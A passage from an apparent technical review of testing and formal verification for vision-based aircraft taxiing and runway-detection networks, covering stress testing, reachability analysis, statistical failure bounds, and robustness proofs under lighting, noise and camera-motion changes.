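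They ran 100 simulations in each of four cloud conditions, at random times between 9 am and 3 pm. After 20 seconds the aircraft was never more than 1.015 m from the centreline, and its heading was always within 2° of the runway's. They did not test the early-morning hours, when TaxiNet had performed very poorly.

Julian and colleagues then used adaptive stress testing, which searches for the most probable sequence of disturbances that ends in failure, defined here as being more than 10 m from the centreline. A disturbance could change each pixel by at most δ on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and smaller changes counted as more probable. Searching over all 128 pixels at every step would have been far too large a task, so a verifier called Marabou calculated which permitted change would alter the steering most in a given direction. The search then had to choose only the direction and the size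 of δ.

With δ limited to 0.027, the search found no failure. With exactly 0.028 at every step, it found a sequence that took the aircraft off the taxiway in 26 steps. At 0.04, pushing the steering the same way every time was enough to cause a failure. At 0.035 that no longer worked, but the search found a less obvious sequence that turned the aircraft right and then sharply left. Random disturbances of the same size never moved the aircraft more than 5 m from the centreline, even when the search picked the most harmful of 5,000 for each image.

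The disturbances had the largest effect when the aircraft crossed the centreline in a gap between two painted dashes. When Julian and colleagues replayed the search's strategy from other starting points, the aircraft reached the edge of the taxiway only when it crossed in a gap. A tester could look for the same weakness without pixel noise by varying where the aircraft crosses the line. The disturbance sequences do not show how often a real aircraft would fail.

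Chakraborty and Bansal (2022), in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, searched over the aircraft's states instead of disturbances. They computed a backward reachable tube, the set of starting states from which the aircraft will leave the runway within a given time. They covered a 150 m stretch of runway with a 101 × 101 × 101 grid of crosstrack error, heading and distance along the runway, just over a million states. X-Plane rendered an image at each grid point, and the network and controller turned it into a steering command.

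The calculation then works backwards from states more than 10 m from the centreline, which are unsafe. It labels a state unsafe if its steering command leads into an unsafe one, and repeats this step to find earlier and earlier unsafe states. The method needs only one image per grid point, whereas separate runs would keep rendering new ones. It took about 6.5 hours, compared with an estimated 67.5 days for simulating a run from every grid point. The resulting tube of unsafe states is approximate because the method has steering commands only at the grid points, so it can help a tester find failures but cannot prove that none remain.

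At 110 m along the runway, the tube was unusually large on one side. Chakraborty and Bansal simulated a run from one of the unsafe states and found that the aircraft followed a painted strip at the side of the runway as if it were the centreline. When they covered the strip in the image with a patch the colour of the runway, the aircraft taxied successfully. It also succeeded at 9 pm, when the strip was too dark to have much effect. At 190 m, however, the aircraft stayed on the runway in the morning but left it at night, because the centreline was too faint.

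Random testing can miss failures like the one involving the side strip. Chakraborty and Bansal needed an average of 145 random runs to hit that failure once, so a tester who stops after 100 runs has about an even chance of missing it.

*Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal, 2024) extends the method to five runways, three times of day, and clear and overcast skies. It replaces the grid calculation with a neural network that learns which states are unsafe, so the result is again approximate. Neither cloud nor the aircraft's evening shadow made much difference, which seems to contradict the VerifAI study.

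The two studies differ in ways that could account for this. The network that Chakraborty and colleagues tested takes heavily reduced images, and they attribute its steadiness under cloud to the averaging. They also counted a run as a failure only if the aircraft left the runway, which on the runway they analysed in detail meant straying 10 m from the centreline. A shadow that pushed the aircraft 3 m off course would violate Boeing's requirement but would not count as a failure in their study. Any finding that shadows are harmless must therefore specify the network and the limit to which it applies.

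They found other problems that depend on the runway, such as yellow lines that misled the network on one test runway. They also compared the size of the network's errors with the outcome of the run. The aircraft recovered from some states despite large errors, while from others small errors built up until it left the runway.

### The tyre-mark experiment

The tyre mark that Fremont and colleagues dropped from their search was superimposed on the runway by an X-Plane plugin. It had a negligible effect, which suggests that a single dark streak does not necessarily cause errors, even in a network that a shadow can mislead. This result covers only that rendered mark and the original network.

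The painted side strip caused a failure in only about one in 145 random runs, and only in some light. A tyre mark might matter most where it covers a centreline dash, because it would lengthen the gap between dashes, where Julian and colleagues found their network weakest. They left skid marks and puddles to future work. None of these taxiing studies varied how much rubber covered the runway, so they provide little evidence about touchdown zones where hundreds of landings have darkened the paint.

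### What 4,000 runs without a failure would prove

Suppose a future network completes 4,000 random runs without a single failure. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of that result is (1 − p)⁴⁰⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)⁴⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/4000) ≈ 0.00075

The failure rate is then below about 0.075%, or one run in 1,335, with 95% confidence. For a large number of runs n, 3/n gives nearly the same answer.

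At 30 seconds each, 4,000 runs amount to 33 hours of taxiing, and the bound still allows a failure about every 11 hours. Lowering the bound to one failure in a million runs would take about 3 million runs without a failure, or almost three years of simulated taxiing. Smaller tests give much weaker bounds. In *FalconWing* (2025), a small indoor aircraft with a vision-based controller landed successfully in all ten simulated trials, which on its own rules out only failure rates above 26%.

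When some runs fail, *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses a different formula, Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any measured success rate. With confidence 1 − α, the true rate is at least the measured rate minus √(ln(1/α)/(2n)), where n is the number of runs. The network that succeeded in 82% of about 4,000 runs therefore has a true success rate of at least 80%, with 95% confidence.

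The number of runs needed grows with the square of the precision. *SAVER* (2024) calculated that 381 samples were enough to estimate probabilities for a taxiing test to within 0.1, with 99.9% confidence. By the same formula, estimating them to within 0.01 takes about 38,000 samples.

These bounds apply only to the distribution that supplied the runs. Suppose a network fails whenever it starts on one 100 m stretch of runway between 6 and 7 am under a clear, dry sky. The VerifAI program picks that hour with probability 1/12, that weather with probability 1/9 and that stretch with probability 1/20. The combination comes up on average once in 2,160 runs, so there is about a 16% chance that 4,000 runs never include it. An aircraft that starts from that stretch at 6:30 every day would meet those conditions on every clear, dry morning.

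The bound also requires the network to stay fixed during the test. If engineers retrain it after each failure and repeat the same 4,000 scenes until all of them pass, the final result does not support the 0.075% figure, and they need to test the retrained network on a fresh random sample.

In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) show how a directed search can still yield a failure probability. They tested a network that detects the runway during a landing approach, varying the glide slope angle and the distance to the runway in the X-Plane simulator. They used a statistical model of the results so far to predict where the network would miss the runway and to choose the next cases. The network failed in 571 of 999 cases.

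The detector would not miss the runway in 57% of ordinary approaches, because the search deliberately concentrated on failures. To correct for this, the method weights each case by how often it would occur in operation:

failure probability ≈ Σ p(x) g(x) / Σ p(x)

Here x runs over a fine grid of angles and distances, p(x) is the relative frequency of each combination, and g(x) is 1 where the model predicts a failure and 0 elsewhere. The estimated failure probability was 0.0058. At that rate, random sampling would have produced only about six failures in 999 cases, too few to show much about where they occur.

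The result depends heavily on the distribution p(x). Moss and colleagues assumed that glide slopes cluster around 3° with a standard deviation of 0.5°, but they recommend learning the distribution from flight data. The same detector would have a different failure probability at an airport with steeper approaches. Their two parameters also do not include weather or time of day.

Newer simulators can vary more of these conditions. *PASS* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulator for landing approaches that can change the light, weather and runway appearance, or put birds in front of the camera, while the aircraft follows exactly the same path. As in the shadow experiment, this makes it easy to attribute a larger error to a particular condition. But because the path is set in advance, an error does not change what the camera records next, so these sequences cannot show whether the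 aircraft would recover.

Zhu and colleagues also state that simulated data cannot replace validation on real flights. The choice of simulator matters too. *LARD 2.0* (2026) reports that runway detectors trained only on X-Plane images were particularly brittle when tested on images from other sources.

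## Proofs about brightness, contrast and noise around recorded images

A simulated run tests one lighting setting at a time, whereas a local robustness proof covers a continuous range of changes to one recorded image. Airbus and Boeing have worked with verification researchers on such proofs for changes that resemble lighting. A uniform brightness change shifts all the pixels together, so a single number describes it and the centreline stays visible, whereas noise that changes each pixel independently can erase the line. The correct output also stays the same, because a change in the light does not move the aircraft.

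### Brightness and contrast as extra inputs

Verifiers accept a range for each input of a network, but they have no built-in notion of brightness. Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing*, a joint study by the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and Airbus, solve this by adding a layer in front of the network. A brightness shift adds the same amount b to every pixel x′ᵢ of the recorded image:

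xᵢ = x′ᵢ + b, where −β ≤ b ≤ β

Adding a brightness change b to a recorded pixel is a weighted sum, which a neuron can compute, so a new layer in front of the network can brighten or darken the whole image. This layer has one input for each recorded pixel, which the verifier holds fixed, and one for b, which feeds into every output pixel with weight 1. The verifier then treats b like any other input with a range.

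A contrast change stretches or shrinks each pixel's distance from a mean value μ:

xᵢ = μ + c(x′ᵢ − μ), where 1 − γ ≤ c ≤ 1 + γ

Here c is the only input. For a given image, x′ᵢ − μ is a known number and can be used as the weight on c. These weights differ between images, so each contrast proof needs its own version of the network. Brightness proofs can use the same version for all images.

Three pixels across a runway are enough to show the effect. Let their recorded values be 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5, with the centreline in the middle, and let a small network compute

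y = max(0, x₂ − x₁) + max(0, x₂ − x₃) − 0.4

It reports a centreline in the middle if y is positive. On the recorded image, y = 0.3 + 0.3 − 0.4 = 0.2.

| Change | Pixels | y | Network finds the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.5 + b, 0.8 + b, 0.5 + b | 0.2 | for every b |
| Contrast, μ = 0.6 | 0.6 − 0.1c, 0.6 + 0.2c, 0.6 − 0.1c | 0.6c − 0.4 | if c is above 2/3 |
| Noise, worst case | 0.5 + ε, 0.8 − ε, 0.5 + ε | 0.2 − 4ε | if ε is below 0.05 |

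A verifier would prove the contrast property for γ = 0.3. For γ = 0.4 it would return a counterexample, such as c = 0.6, which gives y = −0.04.

The extra input helps only if the verifier tracks the fact that all the pixels share it. With b between −0.15 and 0.15, interval arithmetic puts the middle pixel between 0.65 and 0.95 and the outer ones between 0.35 and 0.65. Each difference then lies between 0 and 0.6, and y between −0.4 and 0.8, so the verifier returns "unknown". Noise of 0.15 gives the same ranges. Henriksen and Lomuscio (2023), in *Robust Training of Neural Networks against Bias Field Perturbations*, prove that for every network, interval arithmetic gives the same bounds for a brightness shift as for noise of the same size. A method that carries formulas in b through the network computes each difference as (0.8 + b) − (0.5 + b) = 0.3, which proves the property.

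Brightness and noise combine easily, because xᵢ = x′ᵢ + b is still a sum when the verifier lets each x′ᵢ vary by ε. Contrast and noise do not combine in this encoding, because c(x′ᵢ − μ) becomes a product of two unknowns, and a neuron can multiply its inputs only by fixed numbers. Adding the noise after the contrast change would avoid the product. The middle pixel would then be 0.6 + 0.2c + n₂, which is linear in c and the noise n₂, but the encoding would need one noise input per pixel.

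### The Airbus study

Elboher and colleagues applied the method to a prototype network that labels objects on the ground as an aircraft, a vehicle, a person or nothing. The images came from video that Airbus had recorded on 400 flights over two years. The team cropped a 224 × 224 pixel greyscale image around each object and reduced it to 32 × 32. The network had about 8,000 ReLU neurons and labelled 1,145 of 1,342 test images correctly (85.3%). Airbus did not intend to use it in a product in that form.

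For each correctly labelled image, the team checked whether the label stayed the same under five noise levels (0 to 0.2) combined with six brightness levels (0 to 0.5), and separately under nine contrast levels (γ from 0.1 to 0.9, with μ = 0.2585). The verifier, Marabou, had a limit of 22,500 seconds (6.25 hours) per query and 80 hours per image. If every query ran to its limit, the 30 combinations of noise and brightness would take 187 hours per image, so the team needed to skip some.

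They could do so because the sets are nested. A proof for noise of 0.1 also covers noise of 0.05, and a counterexample at 0.05 is also a counterexample at 0.1. The algorithm starts at the highest noise level with no brightness change. If the verifier proves the property, the property also holds for all lower noise levels at that brightness, so the algorithm moves to the next brightness level. If the verifier finds a counterexample, the property fails for all higher brightness levels at that noise level, so the algorithm moves down to the next noise level. It therefore traces a staircase through the grid instead of visiting every cell.

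The noise and brightness analysis finished for 1,097 images. It took 13,231 verifier calls, about 12 per image, and the algorithm deduced 59% of the results without a call. For contrast, a binary search took 3,915 calls and deduced 62% of the results.

| Change | Label proved stable | Counterexample found | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness up to 0.1 | 1,073 | 24 | 0 |
| Brightness up to 0.5 | 958 | 139 | 0 |
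| Noise up to 0.05 | 235 | 325 | 537 |
| Noise up to 0.1 | 14 | 829 | 254 |
| Noise up to 0.05 and brightness up to 0.3 | 100 | 484 | 513 |
| Contrast, γ = 0.1 | 1,103 | 42 | 0 |
| Contrast, γ = 0.5 | 839 | 306 | 0 |
| Contrast, γ = 0.9 | 241 | 901 | 3 |

The contrast rows cover all 1,145 correctly labelled images and the others the 1,097 that finished.

Elboher and colleagues conclude that the network is much more sensitive to noise than to brightness or contrast. At equal sizes, noise must do at least as much harm as brightness, since the noise allowed at a given size includes every uniform brightness shift of that size. Comparing different sizes is more informative. Noise of 0.05 produced counterexamples for 325 images, while brightness shifts up to ten times as large did so for only 139. The conclusion therefore doesn't depend on the many unresolved noise queries.

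They find this somewhat reassuring, because outdoor light is hard to predict, while better cameras and filtering can reduce some of the noise. But neither the brightness set nor the contrast set contains uniform dimming, the simplest change in outdoor light. If a cloud dims the scene by a fifth, every pixel becomes 0.8x′. In the study's contrast formula, c = 0.8 gives 0.8x′ + 0.2μ, so reaching the dimmed image also takes a brightness shift of −0.2μ, or about −0.05. The study left simultaneous brightness and contrast changes to future work. The dimmed image lies in the set that allows noise of 0.1 and brightness of 0.1, but the verifier proved the label stable over that set for only 10 images.

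The percentages also leave out the images the network got wrong to begin with, and 48 more on which the analysis timed out. The network was both correct and provably stable under brightness shifts of 0.1 on 80% of all 1,342 test images.

### Boeing's networks

In 2021, Kouvaros, Kyono and colleagues at Boeing and Imperial College London had already tried proofs on larger images, in *Formal Analysis of Neural Network-based Systems in the Aircraft Domain*. They studied a classifier with about 100,000 neurons that takes colour images of 255 × 255 pixels. It recognises vehicles and people and should report anything else as a novel object. For each of 20 images, they gave the verifier Venus two hours to prove that pixel noise could not change the label. With noise of 0.0001, it succeeded on all 20, in about 42 minutes on average. With 0.001, it succeeded on 6, found counterexamples for 2 and ran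 out of time on 12. With 0.01, it succeeded on none and found 10 counterexamples.

These numbers are very small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, one brightness step of an ordinary 8-bit camera is 1/255, or about 0.004. The only noise level at which all the proofs succeeded is a fortieth of that step. The same study also verified a network that predicts collisions from eight numbers, such as the positions and speeds of two vehicles, and each of those queries took less than a second.

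A third Boeing network estimates an aircraft's pose, meaning its position and orientation, during landing. Kouvaros, Leofante and colleagues describe the network in *Verification of Semantic Key Point Detection for Aircraft Pose Estimation* (2023). It finds 16 key points in the image: the four corners of the runway, four points on the threshold marking and eight on the touchdown markings. A standard geometric algorithm then calculates the pose from the positions of these points in the image. The network has 75 layers and about 2 million parameters. It takes greyscale images, which the software reduces from 4,000 × 3,096 pixels to 112 × 112.

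The property was strict. All 16 key points had to stay on exactly the same pixel. The team tested 20 images, with three hours per query:

| Change | Size | Proved | Counterexample | Timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.00005 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Brightness | 0.0005 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Brightness | 0.05 | 16 | 4 | 0 |
| Contrast | 0.005 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Contrast | 0.05 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Noise | 0.00000001 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
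| Noise | 0.001 | 0 | 8 | 12 |

The brightness and contrast results at 0.05 are useful because a change of about 13 grey levels is visible. The noise proofs cover only changes that a camera operator would not recognise as noise. A counterexample may be less serious than it looks, because moving one key point by a single pixel violates the property even if the pose hardly changes. But one pixel in the reduced image corresponds to about 36 pixels across the original, and the geometric algorithm is sensitive to misplaced points. Drawing conclusions about landing from these results would require a bound on the pose error, which the study did not calculate.

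### Runway detection boxes

Some landing systems first draw a box around the runway and then look for its corners inside the box. The usual measure of the box's accuracy is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the predicted and true boxes share divided by the total area they cover. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if the boxes do not overlap. *Verification for Object Detection* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2024), a study by Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, showed how to prove a lower bound on IoU.

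An existing verifier first finds a range for each of the box's four coordinates under the given change to the image. The remaining problem is to find the worst IoU those ranges allow. Suppose the true box runs from 0 to 10 in both directions, and each predicted coordinate can be off by up to 1. Interval arithmetic puts the shared area between 64 and 100 and the predicted box's area between 64 and 144, so its lower bound on the IoU is 64 / (100 + 144 − 64) ≈ 0.36. This bound is lower than any IoU that can actually occur, because it combines the smallest possible overlap with the largest possible predicted box, and no single box has both.

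Cohen and colleagues avoid this by using the fact that moving any one coordinate towards its true value never lowers the IoU, whatever the other coordinates are. The worst box must therefore have every coordinate at one end of its range, which leaves 16 boxes to check. Here the worst is the one that is too small on every side, with an IoU of 0.64. The exact method can therefore prove a requirement that the IoU is at least 0.5, which interval arithmetic fails to prove.

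One study tested a small network on synthetic 256 × 256 images of approaches to Reykjavík's domestic airport in clear weather. With noise of 0.0006, the exact method proved an IoU of at least 0.5 for 75% of the boxes, compared with 2.8% for interval arithmetic. With brightness shifts of 0.008, about two grey levels, the exact method proved this for 66.7% of the boxes and interval arithmetic for 11.1%. The proofs were weakest when the aircraft was far from the runway. In one approach, a brightness shift of 0.002 lowered the guaranteed IoU to 0.34.

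Cohen and colleagues also suggested combining their result with Boeing's key-point proofs by taking the smaller of the two tolerated changes. For noise, the smaller is 0.00000001, the key-point network's limit. They call this combination naive. If a change in light moves the detection box, the key-point network receives a different crop of the image, which the proof about the original crop does not cover.

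A good IoU does not guarantee a usable box either. The worst box in the example passes the 0.5 threshold but cuts off all four corners of the true box. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) points out that pose estimation becomes unreliable when fewer than three runway corners are visible. The paper therefore also requires the predicted box to contain the whole true box.

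### Light that varies across the image

Real light rarely changes by the same amount everywhere. A bias field multiplies each pixel by a factor that varies smoothly across the image, and can add a smoothly varying amount as well. For one row of n pixels, the simplest multiplying field is

xᵢ = x′ᵢ (a₀ + a₁ i/n)

Because the recorded pixels are known, each changed pixel is linear in a₀ and a₁, and a layer in front of the network can compute it from those two inputs. In the three-pixel image, a₀ = 1 and a₁ = −0.3 multiply the pixels by 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, giving 0.45, 0.64 and 0.35. The output y falls to 0.08, so the network still detects the line. For two-dimensional images, Henriksen and Lomuscio use polynomials with 16 coefficients for the multiplying field and 16 for the added one. Brightness and contrast changes are special cases in which the fields are constant, and they include the simple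 dimming that the Airbus sets left out.

The method works on fairly large networks. *Bias Field Robustness Verification of Large Neural Image Classifiers* (2021) reports analysing models with up to 11 million parameters. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) describes a smaller case, in which a bias field with 16 coefficients, each free to vary by 0.06, was applied to the input of a network with 363,000 parameters. Under Henriksen and Lomuscio's definition, such a field affects different parts of the image very unevenly. The factor can change by only about 6% in one corner, where the position terms are close to 0, and by up to 96% in the opposite corner, where they are all 1.

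A bias field reasonably models light that fades gradually from one side of the picture to the other, as it may when the sun is low. It does not model a shadow, which has an edge. Suppose a shadow halves the brightness of the middle and right pixels in the example. The pixels become 0.5, 0.4 and 0.25, so the painted line in the shadow is darker than the bare runway in the sun. Now y = −0.25, and the network no longer detects the line, even though a proof covers every possible uniform brightness shift.

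A smooth brightness field cannot reproduce the sharp edge of a shadow in a larger image. If the brightness factor drops from 1 to 0.5 between neighbouring pixels, a field that barely changes from one pixel to the next is wrong by about 0.25 on at least one side of the edge. Fremont and colleagues found that the aircraft's own shadow was one of the main causes of failure in TaxiNet. Brightness proofs around images taken at noon would not have revealed this problem.

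These sets also exclude glare. A camera cannot record anything brighter than white, so strong light gives different surfaces the same pixel value. After a brightness shift of 0.5, a camera would record the three pixels as 1, 1 and 1, and the line would disappear. The brightness formula has no upper limit, so it gives 1, 1.3 and 1, and the line stays as visible as before. Two ReLUs per pixel would add the limit, since max(0, z) − max(0, z − 1) clips any value z to the range from 0 to 1. This would cover overexposure of the whole image, but not a bright patch around a low sun or its reflection on a wet runway.

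### Whether a patch proof can model a tyre mark

A tyre mark changes a few pixels by a lot, so the natural way to model it is as a patch where pixels may change while the rest of the image stays fixed. The Boeing key-point study came closest to this by limiting the noise to small areas around the key points, to represent scenes where parts of the view are unclear. Under noise of 0.01, the network was provably stable for all the tested images with areas of size 2, but for none with areas of size 64. Fresh rubber on white paint can darken a pixel by 0.7, 70 times as much as that noise.

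*Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025) allows more pixels to change. In one test on a street scene, it let 41,472 bright pixels change by up to 5/255 and classified each pixel of the network's output as robust, not robust or unknown. Its guarantees are probabilistic. A change of five grey levels is also much fainter than a tyre mark.

A closer model is possible with the same kind of layer. For a mark of known shape and position, let mᵢ be 1 where rubber covers pixel i and 0 elsewhere, and let d be the darkness of the rubber:

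xᵢ = x′ᵢ (1 − d mᵢ)

This is linear in d, so one extra input covers every darkness from no rubber to black. Position is harder to handle this way, because a pixel switches abruptly from clean to covered as the mark moves. The verifier can instead check each position separately. A mark two pixels high and three wide has 98 possible positions in TinyTaxiNet's 8 × 16 image, so checking them all takes 98 queries with one input each. Two such marks have nearly 5,000 combinations of positions, and a hundred marks have far too many to check.

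A mark can also hide information the network needs. In the three-pixel image, rubber on the middle pixel makes the small network fail once d exceeds 0.125. At d = 0.375, the line is exactly as dark as the runway, and no network could find it from those pixels. A sensible specification would therefore allow marks that hide one dash of the centreline while others stay visible.

*Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels* (Brückner and Lomuscio, 2025) mentions earlier proofs for occlusions, where something hides part of the image. Such a proof could cover one mark of a given shape on one recorded image, but none of the runway studies described here has applied one to rubber marks on a runway.

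### How large a network verifiers can handle

Brückner and Lomuscio extend the extra-layer method to blur, including camera shake. Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. A single input z moves the weights from no blur at z = 0 to full blur at z = 1. Because the recorded image is fixed, each blurred pixel is again a linear formula in z. An earlier method covered every possible blur of a given size by letting each pixel vary independently between its neighbours' lowest and highest values. Even with the smallest blur, that method verified at most 30% of the images in any test, and sometimes none. Brückner and Lomuscio explain that changes with few inputs are easier to verify, partly because splitting the input range works well in low dimensions.

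*Dynamic Back-Substitution in Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (Kouvaros, Brückner and colleagues, 2025) computes the bounds faster by dropping neurons from the calculation as soon as their ReLUs turn out to be always on or always off. On image networks with up to 21.8 million parameters, this cut computation time by up to 40% without loosening the bounds.

Ladner and colleagues report that the 2026 verification competition included VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, with changes ranging from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values. It also included two vision transformers (a newer type of image network) and a version of the object detector YOLO, all simplified to make verification possible. The detector takes images of 52 × 52 pixels. The transformers have two or three layers and classify only about 60% of their unaltered test images correctly,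 and their test allowed noise of one grey level.

Parameter count alone is therefore a poor guide to whether a verifier can handle a real runway camera, because the resolution and the size of the change also matter. In 2026, Durand and colleagues still reduced their runway images to 32 × 32 pixels so that verifiers could process them. Their network only decides whether a runway is visible. They counted an image as showing a runway if the runway covered more than 25 pixels, and dropped images in which it covered between 1 and 25. The network still missed 26 of 187 visible runways. Reducing an image that much can remove a distant runway or a worn dash before the image reaches the network.

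### The images between the recorded ones

Even a perfect proof for each of the 1,097 recorded images would not cover the views between them. A brightness set contains pictures from only one camera position. An aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second moves 25 cm in a twentieth of a second, so a picture taken then is outside the set. A noise set allows slightly more movement. If the centreline is 0.3 brighter than the runway, moving its edge by a sixth of a pixel changes the pixel there by 0.05, the noise level at which the Airbus verifier could prove only 235 images stable. Covering movement properly requires a formula for how the picture changes with the camera's position.

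If the test images were an independent random sample of what the camera records in service, the share of images with a proof would estimate how often the network is stable there. But images from the same video are not independent, because they share the same weather, airport and time of day.

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) notes that European and US guidance calls for evidence of stable behaviour across the entire operational design domain, including unusual cases. It describes early verification methods as practical only for small regions of inputs. Local proofs around recorded images fall well short of the coverage that the guidance calls for.

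Supporters of these proofs can reply that measuring sensitivity is useful even when it does not establish safety. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) reports that a draft international standard, ISO/IEC 24029-2, lists sensitivity as one kind of robustness to verify. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) says that nobody can specify every desirable property, so engineers have to choose some. The results can also guide design. The Airbus study pointed to noise as the main weakness, and the detection-box study showed that its network became unstable far from the runway. Engineers can use the same calculations in training. In Henriksen and Lomuscio's experiments, their new training method raised the share of images with a bias-field proof by up to 31% compared with an existing method.

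This is a good argument for using local proofs to compare two versions of a network, but a weaker one for choosing proof over ordinary testing, at least for brightness. Brightness depends on one input, b, so an engineer can run the network at a thousand evenly spaced values of b and will probably find most failures in far less time than a proof takes. The proof adds only the assurance that the network doesn't fail between those values. Testing just ten values for each of a bias field's 16 coefficients would take 10¹⁶ runs per image, so there a proof can establish something that testing cannot.

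## Proofs that use the geometry of the camera and the runway

A brightness proof covers pictures from only one camera position. When the camera moves, geometry gives an exact formula for how the picture changes, as long as the runway is flat and the camera behaves like a pinhole camera.

### From position to picture

A pinhole camera is an idealised camera in which all light passes through a single point. Suppose an object lies X metres to the right of that point, Y metres below it and Z metres ahead. It appears in the image at

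u = f X / Z and v = f Y / Z

where u and v count pixels to the right of the image centre and below it, and f is the focal length in pixels. The name for this step is projection. Real lenses also bend straight lines, but engineers can measure that distortion and remove it first.

If X, Y and Z all double, the object still projects to the same pixel, so a pixel alone does not determine how far away something is. A flat runway removes this ambiguity. Suppose a camera is 2 m above the runway, looking straight ahead, with a focal length of 100 pixels. Every point on the runway has Y = 2, so a pixel 20 rows below the centre can only show ground 10 m ahead. If the pixel is also 10 columns left of the centre, it shows the spot 1 m to the left.

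Now move the camera half a metre to the right. The spot is 1.5 m to the left, so it appears 15 columns from the centre instead of 10. Ground 20 m ahead shifts by only 2.5 columns. Anyone can therefore calculate the second picture from the first without knowing what is painted on the runway. The map between two views of a plane is a homography, and it always has the form

u₀ = (h₁₁u + h₁₂v + h₁₃) / (h₃₁u + h₃₂v + h₃₃)

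v₀ = (h₂₁u + h₂₂v + h₂₃) / (h₃₁u + h₃₂v + h₃₃)

Here (u, v) is a pixel in the new picture, and (u₀, v₀) is its source, the place in the old picture that shows the same ground. The nine numbers depend on how the camera moved. For the half-metre step, the formulas reduce to u₀ = u + 0.25v and v₀ = v.

Turning the camera by a yaw angle ψ gives

u₀ = f (f sin ψ + u cos ψ) / (f cos ψ − u sin ψ)

For the central pixel, u is 0 and the formula becomes f tan ψ. With a focal length of 100 pixels, a 1° turn moves this pixel's source by about 1.75 pixels. Fifty columns to the right of the centre, the same turn moves the source by 2.20 pixels, so the picture stretches as well as slides. The calculation requires flat ground if the camera changes position, but not for a pure turn, because the camera then stays at the same point and distance does not affect the calculation.

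### Bounding each pixel as the camera moves

Durand and colleagues turned this geometry into a proof method. It takes one recorded image and a range of camera movement, such as a yaw between 0° and 1°, and checks whether the network's output stays the same throughout the range. Verifiers handle brightness shifts easily because each pixel's value changes along a straight line, but camera turns are harder because the values follow curves.

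The method finds that curve by locating the pixel's source and averaging the recorded pixels around it. Suppose a painted line of brightness 0.8 covers the central pixel of the image and the pixel to its right, and the next pixel in that row is bare runway of brightness 0.5. As the angle increases from zero, the central pixel's value stays at 0.8 until 0.57° and then falls. At 1° its source lies three quarters of the way from the last line pixel to the first runway pixel, so its value is about 0.58.

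Verification requires straight lines that stay above and below this curve, and the method fits them to samples. At 0°, 0.5° and 1° the pixel's values are 0.80, 0.80 and 0.58, and a line through the last two points lies on or above all three. At 0.57°, however, the line has dropped to 0.77 while the pixel is still at 0.80, so the line is not a sound upper bound.

A Lipschitz constant, the limit on how fast a quantity can change, bounds the error of the line. The pixel's value changes by at most 0.3 for each pixel that the source moves, and the source moves about 1.75 pixels per degree, so the value changes by at most about 0.52 per degree. The line falls by 0.45 per degree, so the gap between the curve and the line can change by at most 0.97 per degree. The gap is zero at 0.5° and at 1°, so in between it cannot exceed 0.97 × 0.5 / 2, or about 0.24.

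That limit is far too loose, so the method takes another sample in the middle and repeats the calculation for each half. It drops any piece whose limit is no more than a small tolerance above the largest gap found so far. With a tolerance of 0.01, the search here ends with a figure between 0.033 and 0.043. Raising the line by that amount makes it a sound bound at every angle, including unsampled ones.

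The denominator in the homography formula can reach zero, where the source point goes to infinity and no Lipschitz constant exists. Durand and colleagues found that for yaw this happens only beyond 72°, far outside the few degrees they tested. They also proved that the source point moves fastest at one of at most three angles, so the software only has to check those. To tighten the bounds, they fit a separate line in each half of the range. They then pass the lines for all pixels to the verifier Venus, which they modified to accept sloping bounds instead of fixed ranges.

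They compared their software with an earlier method that handles rotations of the picture in its own plane but not perspective. On small photographs rotated by up to 5°, their software cut the average time per image by 89%, from 910 to 99 seconds, but tightened the bounds by only about 1%. For rotations up to 20°, it cut the time by 40% and tightened the bounds by 7%.

### A runway classifier that fails the test

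The same study applied the method to the runway classifier mentioned earlier, which takes 32 × 32 images and reports only whether a runway is present. The classifier is meant to help a pilot decide whether to continue an approach. The study tested only images that the network labelled correctly. The verifier certified 16% of them for camera movements of 10 cm and 1% for turns of 1°.

This is a poor result for a network whose training images included random rotations, shifts and perspective distortion. It is also a little puzzling, because with a focal length of 100 pixels, a sideways step of 10 cm shifts a runway 300 m away by only 0.03 pixels. Either the network's output is close to changing on most images, or the verifier left many queries unresolved. Durand and colleagues interpret the result as a lack of robustness and call for training methods that address it.

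Larger movements are much harder to certify. On a standard network that reads handwritten digits, the share of certified images fell from 76% for turns of up to 1° to 25% for 5° and none for 10°. The suggested remedy is the usual one, splitting the range into smaller parts.

When the camera turns, scenery enters the view that the recorded image does not contain, so verification also requires an assumption about what fills the gap at the edge. On small photographs turned by up to 2.5°, the verifier certified 34% of images when the gap was filled with black and 42% when the border pixels were repeated, so some of the measured fragility comes from how the gap is filled.

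### Building the runway into the network

*NNLander-VeriF* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2022) computes the image from the runway's geometry instead of using recorded images, so its proof can cover whole regions of camera positions. It models the runway as two edge lines, 40 m apart and 3,000 m long. Each pixel in the 16 × 16 image is 1 if an edge line crosses it and 0 otherwise.

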